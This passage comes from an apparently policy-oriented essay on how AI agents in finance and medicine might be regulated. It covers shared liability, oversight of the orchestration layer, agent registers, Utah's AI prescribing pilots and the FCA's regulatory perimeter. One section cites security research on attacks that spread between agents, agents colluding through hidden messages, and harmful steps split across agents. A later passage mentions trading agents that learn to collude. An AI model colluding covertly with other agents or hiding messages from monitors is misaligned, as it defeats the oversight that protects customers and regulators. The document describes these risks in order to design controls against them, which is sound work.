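Sharing duties could leave each company with a good excuse. Suppose a bank's savings agent takes out an expensive £200 loan for a customer who has £1,000 in an account elsewhere. The developer had warned that its model tends to treat overdue bills as urgent. The supplier that built the agent followed the bank's specification, which didn't mention accounts at other banks. The bank had tested the agent thoroughly, but only on customers who kept all their money at the bank. If each company owes the customer only reasonable care, the customer might lose a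 case against all three.

The customer is much better off if the bank is responsible for the outcome and can then recover money from any suppliers that were at fault. Reed and colleagues seem to intend this, since they would leave the main responsibility with the firm using the AI. Shared duties leave nobody responsible only if legislators use them to replace that firm's duty instead of adding to it.

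Authorities have already rejected the excuse that the software made the decision. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator answered that an organisation is responsible for a system it chooses to use. But strict duties tend to soften in practice. Regulators often ask a firm that has followed official guidance only to fix the problem for the future.

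Making the bank answerable means it will sometimes pay for a failure it could not have prevented. That seems acceptable, since the bank chose to use the agent, profits from it and can insure against mistakes. The same rule is harder to justify for a small business that rents an agent on terms it cannot negotiate. And if a private person runs the agent, there may be no regulated firm to carry the main duty.

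### Controlling the layer that coordinates agents

Some failures occur in the exchange between agents. One agent might read a bank balance, another search for a loan and a third submit the application, while a coordinating program, which engineers call the orchestration layer, assigns the tasks and passes on the results. Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift to this layer, because interaction among agents creates new ways for a system to depart from what people intended.

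Security research gives these proposals some support. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) describes attacks that spread from one agent to another, agents that collude through hidden messages, and coordinated attacks in which each step looks harmless alone. Securing each agent separately would not stop these attacks, so someone has to check the traffic between agents.

Hacker and Holweg would regulate agents under the EU's AI Act as AI systems with distinct obligations, instead of relying on the rules for the general-purpose models inside them. This would close a gap, because Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily in its high-risk category, which has the heaviest duties for such systems.

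Their other proposals concern contracts. A "traffic light" scheme would require more authorisation for tasks with more operational risk. For the savings agent, comparing interest rates might be green, moving money between the customer's own accounts amber, and borrowing red. A law would also list legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. These proposals resemble the CFA Institute's idea of stricter rules for more autonomous systems, but they set limits for each task, so one agent could be free to do some things and not others.

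A coordinating program is a good place for such limits when one company runs it. For example, the company can have the program hold every loan application until the customer approves it. But when a shopper's agent negotiates with a seller's agent on the open internet, there may be no single program coordinating both. And someone who runs the whole system at home can remove the limits.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of control for AI in finance: software beside each model that blocks forbidden behaviour within milliseconds, monitoring by the firm, agents run by the regulator, and independent audits. The regulator's agents would read anonymised data from many firms and look for patterns that no firm could see alone, such as trading systems that have learned to collude. This would address the problem of agents having separate owners, but only among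 firms that supply the data.

### Putting the agent on a register

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) also discusses Kolt's example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million, and asks whom an unpaid supplier would sue. If the agent orders 5,000 lamps from a factory and never pays, the factory would most obviously sue the person who instructed the agent, but it may not know who that is.

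The law solved a similar problem for companies by requiring them to register. A company's entry in a public register lists an address and someone who can accept legal papers, so a creditor doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield proposes the same for highly autonomous AI agents that act in markets. Each agent would have a lasting public identity, and if the law makes its user or developer liable for what it does, the register would link the agent to that person or company.

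The register would leave open who is liable, and a legislature could choose the user, the company that built the model or, eventually, the agent. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will need to own property and appear in court in their own names, as companies do. They would then also need assets or insurance, since anyone who won a case against an agent with no money would collect nothing.

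Registration is more effective if the people who deal with agents must check it. Hadfield's proposal would legally require anyone transacting with an agent to verify that its registration was valid, much as employers must check that a worker may legally work. A regulator could then withdraw the registration of an agent that broke the rules, and businesses would have to stop dealing with it. The agent's owner would quickly lose the income from it, even if the regulator could not reach the computer running it.

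Hadfield and two colleagues had earlier proposed a separate register for the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew about. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. The duty to register would fall on companies, but it would depend on how advanced their models were. The government would use this register to learn what developers were building, while a business could use the agent register to find out whom to sue over an agent's actions.

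Private platforms have started to consider registers too. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), an analysis of a platform called Agentverse, recommends a register, along with an unalterable log of every agent's actions and a way to hand tasks to a human. Hadfield accepts that private schemes can work among their own members but thinks only a public register can deal with harm to outsiders.

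#### What to count, and who would stay off

A regulator would first have to decide what counts as one agent. If Meta's Muse is a single entry, withdrawing its registration over one dangerous fault would cut off all of its 10 million or more users. If each user's copy has its own entry, the regulator could stop one misbehaving copy, but the others would keep the fault. A register might therefore need an entry for the product and another for each user's copy. It would also need a rule for an agent that starts a dozen helper agents and shuts them down an hour later.

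Unregistered agents are the harder problem. Owners with something to hide have the strongest reason not to register them. An agent that logs in with its owner's password and fills in an ordinary web form may look exactly like a person, so the business on the other side won't know to check for a registration. Making businesses ask every customer to prove they are human would burden millions of people who have never used an agent.

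Registration could still be useful even if some agents were never registered. Banks, brokers and large shops have good reasons to want a known person behind each automated customer, and if they refuse unregistered agents, most commercial operators will probably register. This would improve accountability in ordinary disputes over payment and delivery. It would help much less with deliberate fraud, or with an agent that can do damage without dealing with any business that checks registration.

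### Driving as the function, a company as the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates an activity, driving, and makes a company responsible for it. It combines the two more neatly than any proposal for software agents. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The government can authorise a vehicle to travel this way only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

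Every authorisation must name an "authorised self-driving entity", which would usually be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving software. This company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and it must ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting the standard after it goes on sale. If it fails, the authorities can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

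The Act divides the remaining duties according to who can carry them out. A person sitting in the car while it drives itself is the "user-in-charge". She is not criminally liable for the way the car drives, so if it runs a red light the authorities pursue the company. But she must take over when the car properly signals her to, and she must still keep it insured. If the journey needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it.

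Reed and colleagues describe part of the approval process as effectively a driving test for vehicles. They base their human standard for agents partly on this Act, which requires vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They also caution that such certification rules are specific to one activity, so it is hard to draw general lessons from them.

The same design could work for agents that arrange loans. A law could require authorisation to supply an agent that borrows money for consumers, and each authorisation could be required to name one company responsible for the agent's choices. Customers would have to keep their income details up to date but would not be blamed for a foolish loan the agent chose.

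The comparison is weaker for a general-purpose assistant. A self-driving car does one job, already has a number plate, and drives on roads where the police can stop it. An assistant might arrange a loan once in 10,000 tasks, and its developer may not have designed it to arrange loans. The Act also has no enforcement record to learn from, because the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

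### Utah's prescribing pilots

In most places, only a licensed professional can prescribe medicine. Utah has not changed that rule for AI in general, but it already has a state office that can relax a rule for a single company by agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one named company, one product and one defined set of tasks. The first term lasts at most twelve months, with up to two one-year extensions. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign each agreement.

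The state therefore decides whether a company needs permission based on what its AI does, and then attaches conditions to the company. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI have agreements for AI that renews existing prescriptions. Nolla Health has permission for AI that diagnoses mild acne and issues new prescriptions for it.

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, explains how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle of her current medicine. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It cannot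 change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

Human review loosens in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported the equivalent stages for Nolla.

| Physician's role | Doctronic, original terms | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
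| Reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

The state later tightened the terms of Doctronic's first stage. Under the original terms, the system could have completed 250 routine renewals of blood pressure tablets and then begun renewing blood thinners without prior review. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to the next stage. The state also removed two drugs from the list of nearly 200.

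Even so, the early stages can detect only fairly common errors. If doctors check 250 independent cases and find no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2% (a rule of thumb for 95% confidence is three divided by the number of cases). At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious mistakes. For Nolla's 100 patients, the upper limit would be 3%, though a mistake with an acne cream is usually less dangerous. Later reviews help by adding cases, but by then the patient may already have taken the medicine.

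Doctronic's benchmarks include how often doctors agree with the AI, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and how satisfied patients are. None compares patients' health with that of similar people who renewed prescriptions through a doctor. In its application, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Company staff took part in the study, which did not test renewals.

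#### Who answers for a bad prescription

A licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription, and the office says that the licensing standards for these professionals remain unchanged. But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing agency promised not to take action against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A patient can still sue, but the doctor's licence is not at risk, and that risk is normally what makes a doctor's signature meaningful.

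The company carries more of the burden. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns about, and sends the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals and disagreements with doctors. The state can end the agreement at any time. Companies in these pilots must also have malpractice insurance that covers AI, or enough money to insure themselves. The office's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

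This is a clearer arrangement than dividing responsibility between a doctor who saw nothing and a developer who never met the patient. But it requires officials to negotiate each agreement, list the permitted drugs and check the company's figures. Utah can do that for a handful of companies but not for every small business that connects an agent to a lender or a pharmacy, so a wider scheme would need standard conditions that companies could meet without individual negotiation.

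### The three savings agents under a combined scheme

In the bank's case, a combined scheme would fill the main gap in each approach. The bank would have to check the loan, and the developer would have to test the model. If the agent borrowed £200 for a customer with £1,000 in savings, the bank would compensate the customer and could then use its contract to find out whether a fault in the model caused the mistake.

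A general-purpose AI company would have the same duty as the bank when its assistant arranged a loan. It would also have further duties because of its size, such as looking for small faults that affect every subscriber. Utah's method suggests a way to start, in which a person could approve the first few hundred loans and review later ones after they were made. The regulator could keep the assistant at the first stage if it performed badly.

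The consumer who runs an agent at home gains the least. A combined scheme would not change the developer's or the lender's duties, and registration would add little, because the lender already knows who the borrower is. Registration might help the lender notice that 5,000 applications in one hour came from the same software, which could be a sign of a fault. It is doubtful that this justifies making private individuals register the program that manages their money.

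### The price of overlap

A company under several sets of rules may have to prove the same thing several times. Reed and colleagues give the example of an EU bank that uses AI to score loan applicants. It must comply with data protection law, the AI Act, investment and consumer credit rules, and equality law, which set different requirements for the same system. If monitoring for one regulator reveals bias, the bank may discover that it has broken several laws at once, which gives it another reason not to look for bias.

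Suppliers face a similar problem across borders. If 20 countries each extend their financial rules to the same AI developer, it may receive 20 sets of questions about one model, and an answer that satisfies one regulator may displease another. The EU has reduced this burden within finance by letting financial regulators supervise compliance with the AI Act, so the same regulator can apply both sets of rules, though banks still have to meet both.

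Overlapping powers also cause disputes between regulators, as they did in Utah. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) in April to object to the Doctronic pilot and to complain that it had learned of the agreement late. OAIP and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL) replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noting that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

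In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records before renewing a prescription. This question was as much medical as legal, and it came up more than six months after the state had signed the agreement. The office now takes new proposals to a working group of the board before approving them. Companies wait longer for permission, but doctors can raise such questions before the AI starts to prescribe.

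## Can a regulator tell which activity a general-purpose agent is performing?

Utah's officials know what Doctronic's system does because their agreement with the company lists the system's tasks. No such list exists for a general-purpose agent, which might explain pensions, choose a fund and buy it in one conversation. An activity rule applies only once the activity starts, so someone has to notice when that happens. People who prefer rules on companies doubt that anyone can do this reliably. UK retail finance is a good test of that doubt because its rules depend on activities and its regulator spent much of 2026 working out how they apply to chatbots and agents.

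### The legal tests

The test for needing the FCA's permission has three main conditions: a specified activity, a specified product or investment, and acting by way of business. The Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA's board, explains the business condition as acting "continuously and for commercial purposes" (Mills, 2026, *AI and the future of retail financial services*).

All three conditions must hold, and each excludes some cases. Explaining how inflation erodes savings is not a specified activity. Recommending an ordinary cash savings account is generally outside the rule on investment advice because the account isn't one of the investments the rule covers. The friend at dinner fails only the business condition.

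That last condition is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant. The company behind it is a business and may charge £20 a month, but a subscriber pays the same whether she asks about pensions or recipes. On one reading, the company gives investment advice commercially whenever its paid product recommends a fund. On another, it sells a research and writing tool and isn't in the business of advising anyone. Mills leaves the point open and wants the FCA's lawyers to examine it.

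The line between advice and guidance causes more trouble in practice. An adviser who recommends something to a customer based on that customer's circumstances is giving regulated advice. Someone who supplies information, or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation, is giving guidance. Authorised firms can now also offer "targeted support", a recommendation designed for a group of people with something in common, such as everyone in their fifties whose pension is held in cash.

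Whether a sentence is advice can depend on what came before it. "Many people with thirty years to go before retirement choose a low-cost global share fund" is information when it appears on a web page. If an assistant writes it to a 37-year-old who has just uploaded her payslip and asked what to do with her pension, it is close to a personal recommendation. A regulator who saw only the sentence couldn't tell whether it was information or advice.

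### One conversation, several activities

Suppose this woman pays for a general-purpose agent and talks to it about the £5,000 in her current account. The table applies the tests to what the agent does over the next few weeks. The classifications are only probable, since no court has ruled on a conversation like this one.

| What the agent does | What it most resembles | Where the doubt lies |
|---|---|---|
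| Explains how a share fund differs from a savings account | Information | Very little |
| Lists ten cheap funds in order | Guidance | Who decided the order, and whether a fund company paid for its place |
| Reads her bank statements and names one fund for her | Investment advice | Whether the company is in the business of advising |
| Fills in the order at her broker, which she approves | Arranging an investment | Whether the company or the customer is doing the arranging |
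| Buys and sells each month within limits she has set | Managing investments | Whether the company or the customer is managing the money |
| Finds and applies for a £200 loan when rent is due | Credit broking | Whether the agent introduced her to the lender or only completed a form |

The hardest boundary to see is between listing ten funds and naming one, because nothing outside the conversation marks when the agent crosses it. A user might ask for the list again without the expensive funds, then without the ones that hold oil companies, then without the ones that fell most in the last crash, until one fund is left. The agent never said "buy this", but it used the user's preferences to produce something very like a recommendation.

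An agent's move from talking to acting is much easier to spot. When an order reaches a broker or an application reaches a lender, an authorised firm has a record of the time and amount. The record may not show that an agent was involved, but an investigator can later use it to establish whether somebody bought a fund or took out a loan.

Delegation can also remove the advice altogether. If the woman had told the agent to put her spare money somewhere sensible, it might have bought the fund without recommending anything. A reviewer looking for unsuitable recommendations in the transcript would find none. The agent would have made its choice by buying the fund, so rules on arranging and managing investments would have to cover that choice, as the rule on advice covers a human adviser's recommendation.

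The company offering the agent could use software to flag conversations that look like regulated activity. But such conversations are probably rare, so many of the flags could be wrong. Suppose one conversation in 500 involves a regulated activity, and the software catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would correctly flag 1,900 of the 2,000 that involve a regulated activity and wrongly flag 9,980 others. Only about 16% of the flagged conversations would involve a regulated activity.

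Activity rules don't need perfect recognition if the first consequence of a flag is minor. An accuracy of 16% would be a poor basis for fining anyone, but it would be adequate for making the agent ask about the customer's debts before saying more about funds. About 10,000 people in a million would then get an unnecessary question.

### What the Mills Review found

Mills had more evidence about consumers than about the law. He drew on 140 written submissions, eight focus groups in London and Leeds, and an online survey of 5,026 people with a UK bank account. Yonder Consulting carried out the survey in late April 2026.

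In the survey, 16% of people who do anything to manage their money said they already use AI to help. Use was higher among people reviewing investments (20%) or managing debt (17%) than among those dealing with bills (7%). People mostly use it to summarise, explain and compare, but one in five of those who use it for personal finance had uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements, the kind of material that turns general guidance into something personal.

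In total, 26% of respondents agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among those who already use AI for financial services, 57% agreed. People were less willing to use AI when it took over more of the decision, with 36% willing to use AI that assists them, 30% AI that acts with their permission, and 20% AI that acts by itself within goals they have set.

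The figure that matters most for the perimeter is the share of people who know they have no formal route to redress after bad financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. When Yonder asked, 40% answered correctly, and the other 60% either didn't know or thought they had some protection. Mills doesn't say how that 60% divides, so we can't conclude that most people believe they are covered.

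The survey also can't show how often chatbots make personal recommendations, because it recorded what people say they do with AI, not what the AI told them. Someone who "compares investments" with an assistant might be reading a neutral table or following a personal recommendation, and would give Yonder the same answer in both cases.

Mills concluded that the law's activity-based foundation "remains broadly sound" because a firm that uses AI to give advice faces the same tests as one that employs people to do it. Supporters of activity rules give the same reason.

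Mills then identified three pressures on the regulatory perimeter. Assistants outside it can influence what people do with their money without clearly carrying on a regulated activity, so the people they influence may not be protected. Competition also becomes uneven, because an authorised firm offering targeted support has to address a group, while an unregulated chatbot can tailor its answer to one person's bank statements. Authorised firms told Mills that the rules prevent them from offering anything so personal.

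The way a company makes money from an agent can also help a regulator tell which activity the agent is performing. Mills mentions subscriptions, referral fees, paid placement and routing customers towards preferred products. He had not seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business. But Meta already plans to charge businesses when its Muse agent completes a sale, and a company that earned a fee each time its agent sent someone to a lender would look much more like a credit broker than one that only charged a subscription. A regulator can also inspect revenue more easily than conversations, because it can ask for the contracts.

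Mills arranged the uses of AI by how much people delegate, from using it as a tool to watching it act within agreed limits. In his assessment, the regulatory perimeter, which determines who the rules cover, starts to become seriously difficult to apply about halfway along, when the AI compares options and recommends one but the person still decides. Assistants that recommend products in this way have been available for some time. The rules that make senior managers personally accountable still work well at that stage, as does the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for their customers.

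### What Mills wanted the FCA to do

Mills recommended a review of general-purpose models outside the regulatory perimeter, to be finished within three to six months, or by early January 2027. It would examine how the line between advice and guidance works in conversation, how the business condition applies to general-purpose tools, and how the rules on arranging deals and promoting products apply when one exchange leads into the next. Kirk, Toms and colleagues stress how much this leaves open in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. The FCA could change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or do nothing.

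For the longer term, Mills suggested that the FCA seek direct powers under the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under regulation without making everyone who does it obtain full authorisation. If the Treasury designated "ranking investment products for consumers", an AI company whose assistant ranked funds might have to disclose paid placements, but it wouldn't need permission in advance or a compliance department on the scale of a bank's.

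At present, an assistant is either outside the regulatory perimeter, where almost no financial rules apply, or inside it, where a great many do. Regulators will understandably hesitate to move a product used by millions across the perimeter because of an ambiguous conversation. A lighter category in between would make the decision less drastic and a wrong classification less serious, although somebody would still have to define "ranking".

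Mills also wanted stronger powers over critical third parties, the suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Once the Treasury designates such a supplier, the FCA and the Bank of England can directly oversee its services to financial firms. This is much closer to regulating an entity, and it avoids the recognition problem because regulators don't need to know what any single conversation was about. But the regime currently deals with systemic risks. Regulators could use it to make a developer prepare for an outage that would hit twenty banks at once, but it wouldn't help a subscriber whose assistant chose her a bad fund.

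He also asked for direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which the Competition and Markets Authority can already use. This kind of consumer law applies to traders generally, so it could cover a misleading recommendation even if nobody could agree whether it was regulated advice.

The financial industry broadly supported a perimeter review, unsurprisingly, since it would likely lead to more rules for its unregulated competitors. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, the lawyer Jonathan Herbst said that Mills was asking whether the rules should reflect how people now get financial services, not proposing an immediate crackdown on large technology companies.

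### Is the regulator ignoring a plain breach?

Some critics think no review is necessary because existing law already covers chatbots. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) challenged the FCA's position that people who use general-purpose models are not receiving regulated advice. To test it, he and his colleagues asked several widely available models for financial advice. He accepts that there are legal complications.

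The objection is strong under the logic of activity rules. If function determines whether the rules apply, an assistant that reads someone's bank statements and names a fund for her is advising her, and the company shouldn't escape the rules because the assistant also does unrelated tasks. The FCA takes a different view of models deployed specifically for financial advice, which makes the product's purpose matter a great deal in a regime that is supposed to look at what people do.

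The FCA's caution has some merit, though. A human adviser knows that she is advising, but a company that deploys a general-purpose model may not know how often the model gives advice, or whether it has advised a given customer at all, because the model may name a fund one day and decline to the next in reply to the same question. Because a breach is a crime, prosecutors would have to show that the company was carrying on the business of advising, not merely that its product once produced a sentence that sounded like advice. These difficulties seem a better argument for a clear rule than for leaving things as they are.

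Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, addressed the growing use of AI in finance in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, reported that she called on AI providers to use "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to help consumers understand the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate. Grice also reported that 40% of young investors wrongly believe the FCA regulates chatbots.

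Disclaimers are aimed at that mistake and might well correct some of it, but they don't change the function the software performs. The fund-scoring app that worried the CFA Institute would steer savers just as strongly if it carried a warning.

On the same day, EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that the FCA was incorporating six of the review's recommendations into existing work. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate a change in legislation (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). That seems to rule out the most ambitious of the three options for now. The FCA can still rewrite its guidance, but guidance only explains the perimeter and can't change it.

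### Where the FCA drew the line for agents

The FCA took a firmer position once agents began to act. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Some agents will need authorisation when they launch, and others may need it later as they develop. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) draws the line between giving information and acting. Once an agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the firm behind it must work out which of those activities need permission.

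The FCA said that describing a business as a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, and that it would use its powers to intervene against unauthorised services if necessary. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists the activities that may need permission, including payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice.

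Advice is on that list, so an agent that only talks isn't automatically exempt from regulation. Mills found that the perimeter comes under strain when AI starts recommending, but by November the FCA's main concern had shifted to AI that starts transacting. That boundary is the easiest to see, and focusing on it is sensible for enforcement because moving money leaves a record. But the regulatory status of an assistant that recommends a fund and lets the customer place the order remains about as uncertain as it was in March.

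The FCA also conceded that classification can be complex when a language model relies on personalised context. An assistant that remembers a customer's salary from a conversation in June could turn a general answer in November into a personal one, and the customer and anyone reading the November transcript might not realise. The FCA says it will therefore keep assessing agents as they change.

Authorised firms remain responsible for AI systems that somebody else built, and they also have to prepare for customers who send their own agents. According to Albu, a firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has agreed to, what the agent may do, and whether to accept payments the agent orders. If a bank could identify agents, its records would show which orders came from them, and this would make the regulator's work much easier.

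O'Hanlon (2026) reported on 30 November in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA had followed this with examples of good and poor practice, and had said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms and technology companies, but Stan reported that it had set no date.

#### Four regulators and one agent

A single purchase can fall under several regulators at once, and none of them needs to decide which one activity the agent is performing. Suppose an agent reads a customer's email, sees that she has booked a holiday and buys her travel insurance. The FCA would be interested in the sale of insurance, the data protection regulator (the ICO) in the reading of the email, and the CMA in whether the agent misled her about the alternatives.

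Those three work with the communications regulator, Ofcom, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how existing law applies to personal agents and how the four will work together. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter to ministers about what the regulators expect of companies that bring these products to market.

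Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the letter's complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". This makes it harder in practice to recognise what agents do, because a regulator can study a product from outside, but only the company knows which tools the agent can call, what it remembers and how often people use it for financial tasks. An agent that applies for a loan could as easily apply for a benefit, but Loosemore, who writes about digital government, also points out that the regulators' concern is consumers and that no senior minister has said how agents should deal with public services.

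### The EU's test of intended purpose

The EU's AI Act tries to determine a system's activity before anyone uses it. A system can count as high-risk because of its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider (roughly, the developer) intends, based on the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documents. The listed purposes include assessing whether a person is creditworthy.

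This works well for a narrow product, and in some ways better than the British approach. If a company sells software for scoring loan applicants, an official can classify it from the brochure without reading customer files. The company also knows its duties before launch.

A general-purpose agent is hard to classify because its provider advertises it as able to help with almost anything. If "almost anything" includes scoring loan applicants, every general-purpose agent is high-risk, and its provider must meet the heaviest duties for such systems because of a use that may never happen. If a use counts only when the provider specifically mentions it, hardly any general-purpose agent is high-risk, even one that many small lenders use to score applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues found that most agents have an uncertain status, and that status therefore depends a good deal on the provider's wording.

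Defenders of the Act can reasonably reply that the definition includes promotional material, so a provider can't forbid credit scoring in its terms of use while advertising the agent to lenders. The Act also gives the provider's duties to a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, such as a lender who uses a general-purpose system to score applicants. Responsibility then follows the use, much as it would under an activity rule.

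This reply works for a lender, which knows what it is doing and can keep records. It is less convincing for a ten-person firm that connects an agent to its inbox and finds months later that the agent has been sorting loan applicants. It also doesn't help the agent's user. An agent that borrows £200 for its user isn't assessing her creditworthiness, since the lender does that. The Act's list of high-risk purposes doesn't mention choosing investments or loans on a consumer's behalf. Colorado's lawmakers left a similar gap.

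Providers and lenders have not yet had to comply with these duties. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for purposes such as credit scoring. The delay gives officials more time to explain how the test applies to general-purpose systems, but it also means there will be no enforcement record for at least another year.

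### When one service turns into another

Even an authorised firm that accepts all the rules may not know which ones to apply. The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, distinguishes services such as advising a client, managing her portfolio and carrying out her orders. British rules still follow the same pattern. The service determines how much the firm must find out about the client.

A firm that advises a customer or manages her portfolio must check suitability, which covers her knowledge and experience, her aims, and whether she can afford to lose the money. A firm that sells her a complex product without advice must check only appropriateness, which is whether she has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If she asks for a simple product on her own initiative, the firm may not have to check either.

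A retired fund manager needs £50,000 next year to repair her roof and is considering a complex, volatile product. She passes the appropriateness test because she understands the product, but fails the suitability test because she can't afford a bad year. Whether an agent may go ahead therefore depends on which service it is providing, and in one conversation it might answer her questions, recommend the product and then place the order.

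Mills makes this argument more generally, warning that activity-based tests designed for discrete roles may become less effective as interactions become continuous. The problem already exists with human brokers, who can drift from taking an order into giving an opinion. But a firm can train a broker to stop and say that he is not allowed to advise. An agent that is useful because it combines the steps will seem worse to its customers each time it stops.

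One remedy is to apply the strictest test to the whole conversation. This would be expensive with a human adviser, because checking suitability takes time. An agent with access to the customer's accounts may already have most of the information, so the extra cost could be small. But the firm would still annoy people who only wanted to know what a bond is, and it would have to hold sensitive information about them that it wouldn't otherwise need. A compromise would be to let the agent explain things freely but require the full check before it names a product or places an order. This would also give regulators a fixed point in the conversation to inspect.

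### What would settle the question

Most of this dispute is about facts that someone could collect. Nobody has published a count of how often general-purpose agents in ordinary use recommend particular financial products, or how often the agents then buy them. Mills recommends continuously monitoring how much consumers rely on AI and what harm follows. That would help, though an audit of real use would help more.

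An audit could take a sample of conversations, with the users' consent and their names removed, and ask two experienced lawyers to classify each one independently. If the lawyers mostly agreed, the law would be clear enough, and developers would then need to build software that classified conversations the same way. If they disagreed about, say, a third of the conversations that mentioned a particular fund, better software wouldn't help, because there would be no right answer for it to find, and Parliament or the FCA would have to redraw the legal boundary.

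If one conversation in 500 is regulated, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 20 regulated ones, give or take nine. Auditors would do better to select conversations that mention money and then correct for the bias this introduces. They would also need each customer's whole history, since an agent may be relying on something the customer told it months ago. Reading whole histories makes the privacy problem worse, which is probably the best argument for having an independent body do the work under strict rules.

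Regulators could supplement this with test customers. A tester with an invented salary, debts and savings could ask each of the main assistants the same questions every month and note when one names a product or offers to buy it. This is a more systematic version of what Fatchett and his colleagues did, and it doesn't need the companies' cooperation. It would show what the agents can do, but not how often real people ask them to do it.

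For agents that take actions, the most useful check would be to compare the agent's log with the records of the bank, broker or lender it dealt with. If nearly every loan that a lender recorded as coming from an agent was also logged as a loan by the agent company, regulators could use those logs to enforce a rule on arranging credit. If many were logged only as "form submitted", or the lender did not know that an agent was involved, regulators could not see the activity they were meant to regulate. That would considerably strengthen the case for placing duties on the company that supplies the agent, whatever the agent is doing.

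## Does activity move to where the rules are lighter?

Even if a regulator can recognise an activity, a company can change its product, size or address until a rule no longer applies. Supporters of activity rules say that rules on one kind of firm push business towards other kinds, which is Goodhart's boundary problem. Supporters of company rules reply that firms can just as easily redesign the activity. Economists have measured the movement of business between kinds of firm fairly well in American banking, but they have measured the redesign of activities much less. Nobody appears to have measured either for AI agents.

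### Mortgages that left the banks

A shadow bank is a lender that does not take insured deposits. Despite the name, many are ordinary companies. Between 2007 and 2015, shadow banks roughly doubled their share of new American home loans. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2018) tried to explain why in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*.

Regulation and technology could each explain the timing. Banks faced tougher capital requirements, closer supervision and lawsuits over old mortgages, while online lenders had made it easier to apply without visiting a branch. To separate the two explanations, Buchak and colleagues compared places where the new burdens on banks were heavier with places where they were lighter. Banks cut back more where the burdens were heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the mortgage market, the researchers estimated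 that regulation accounted for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%.

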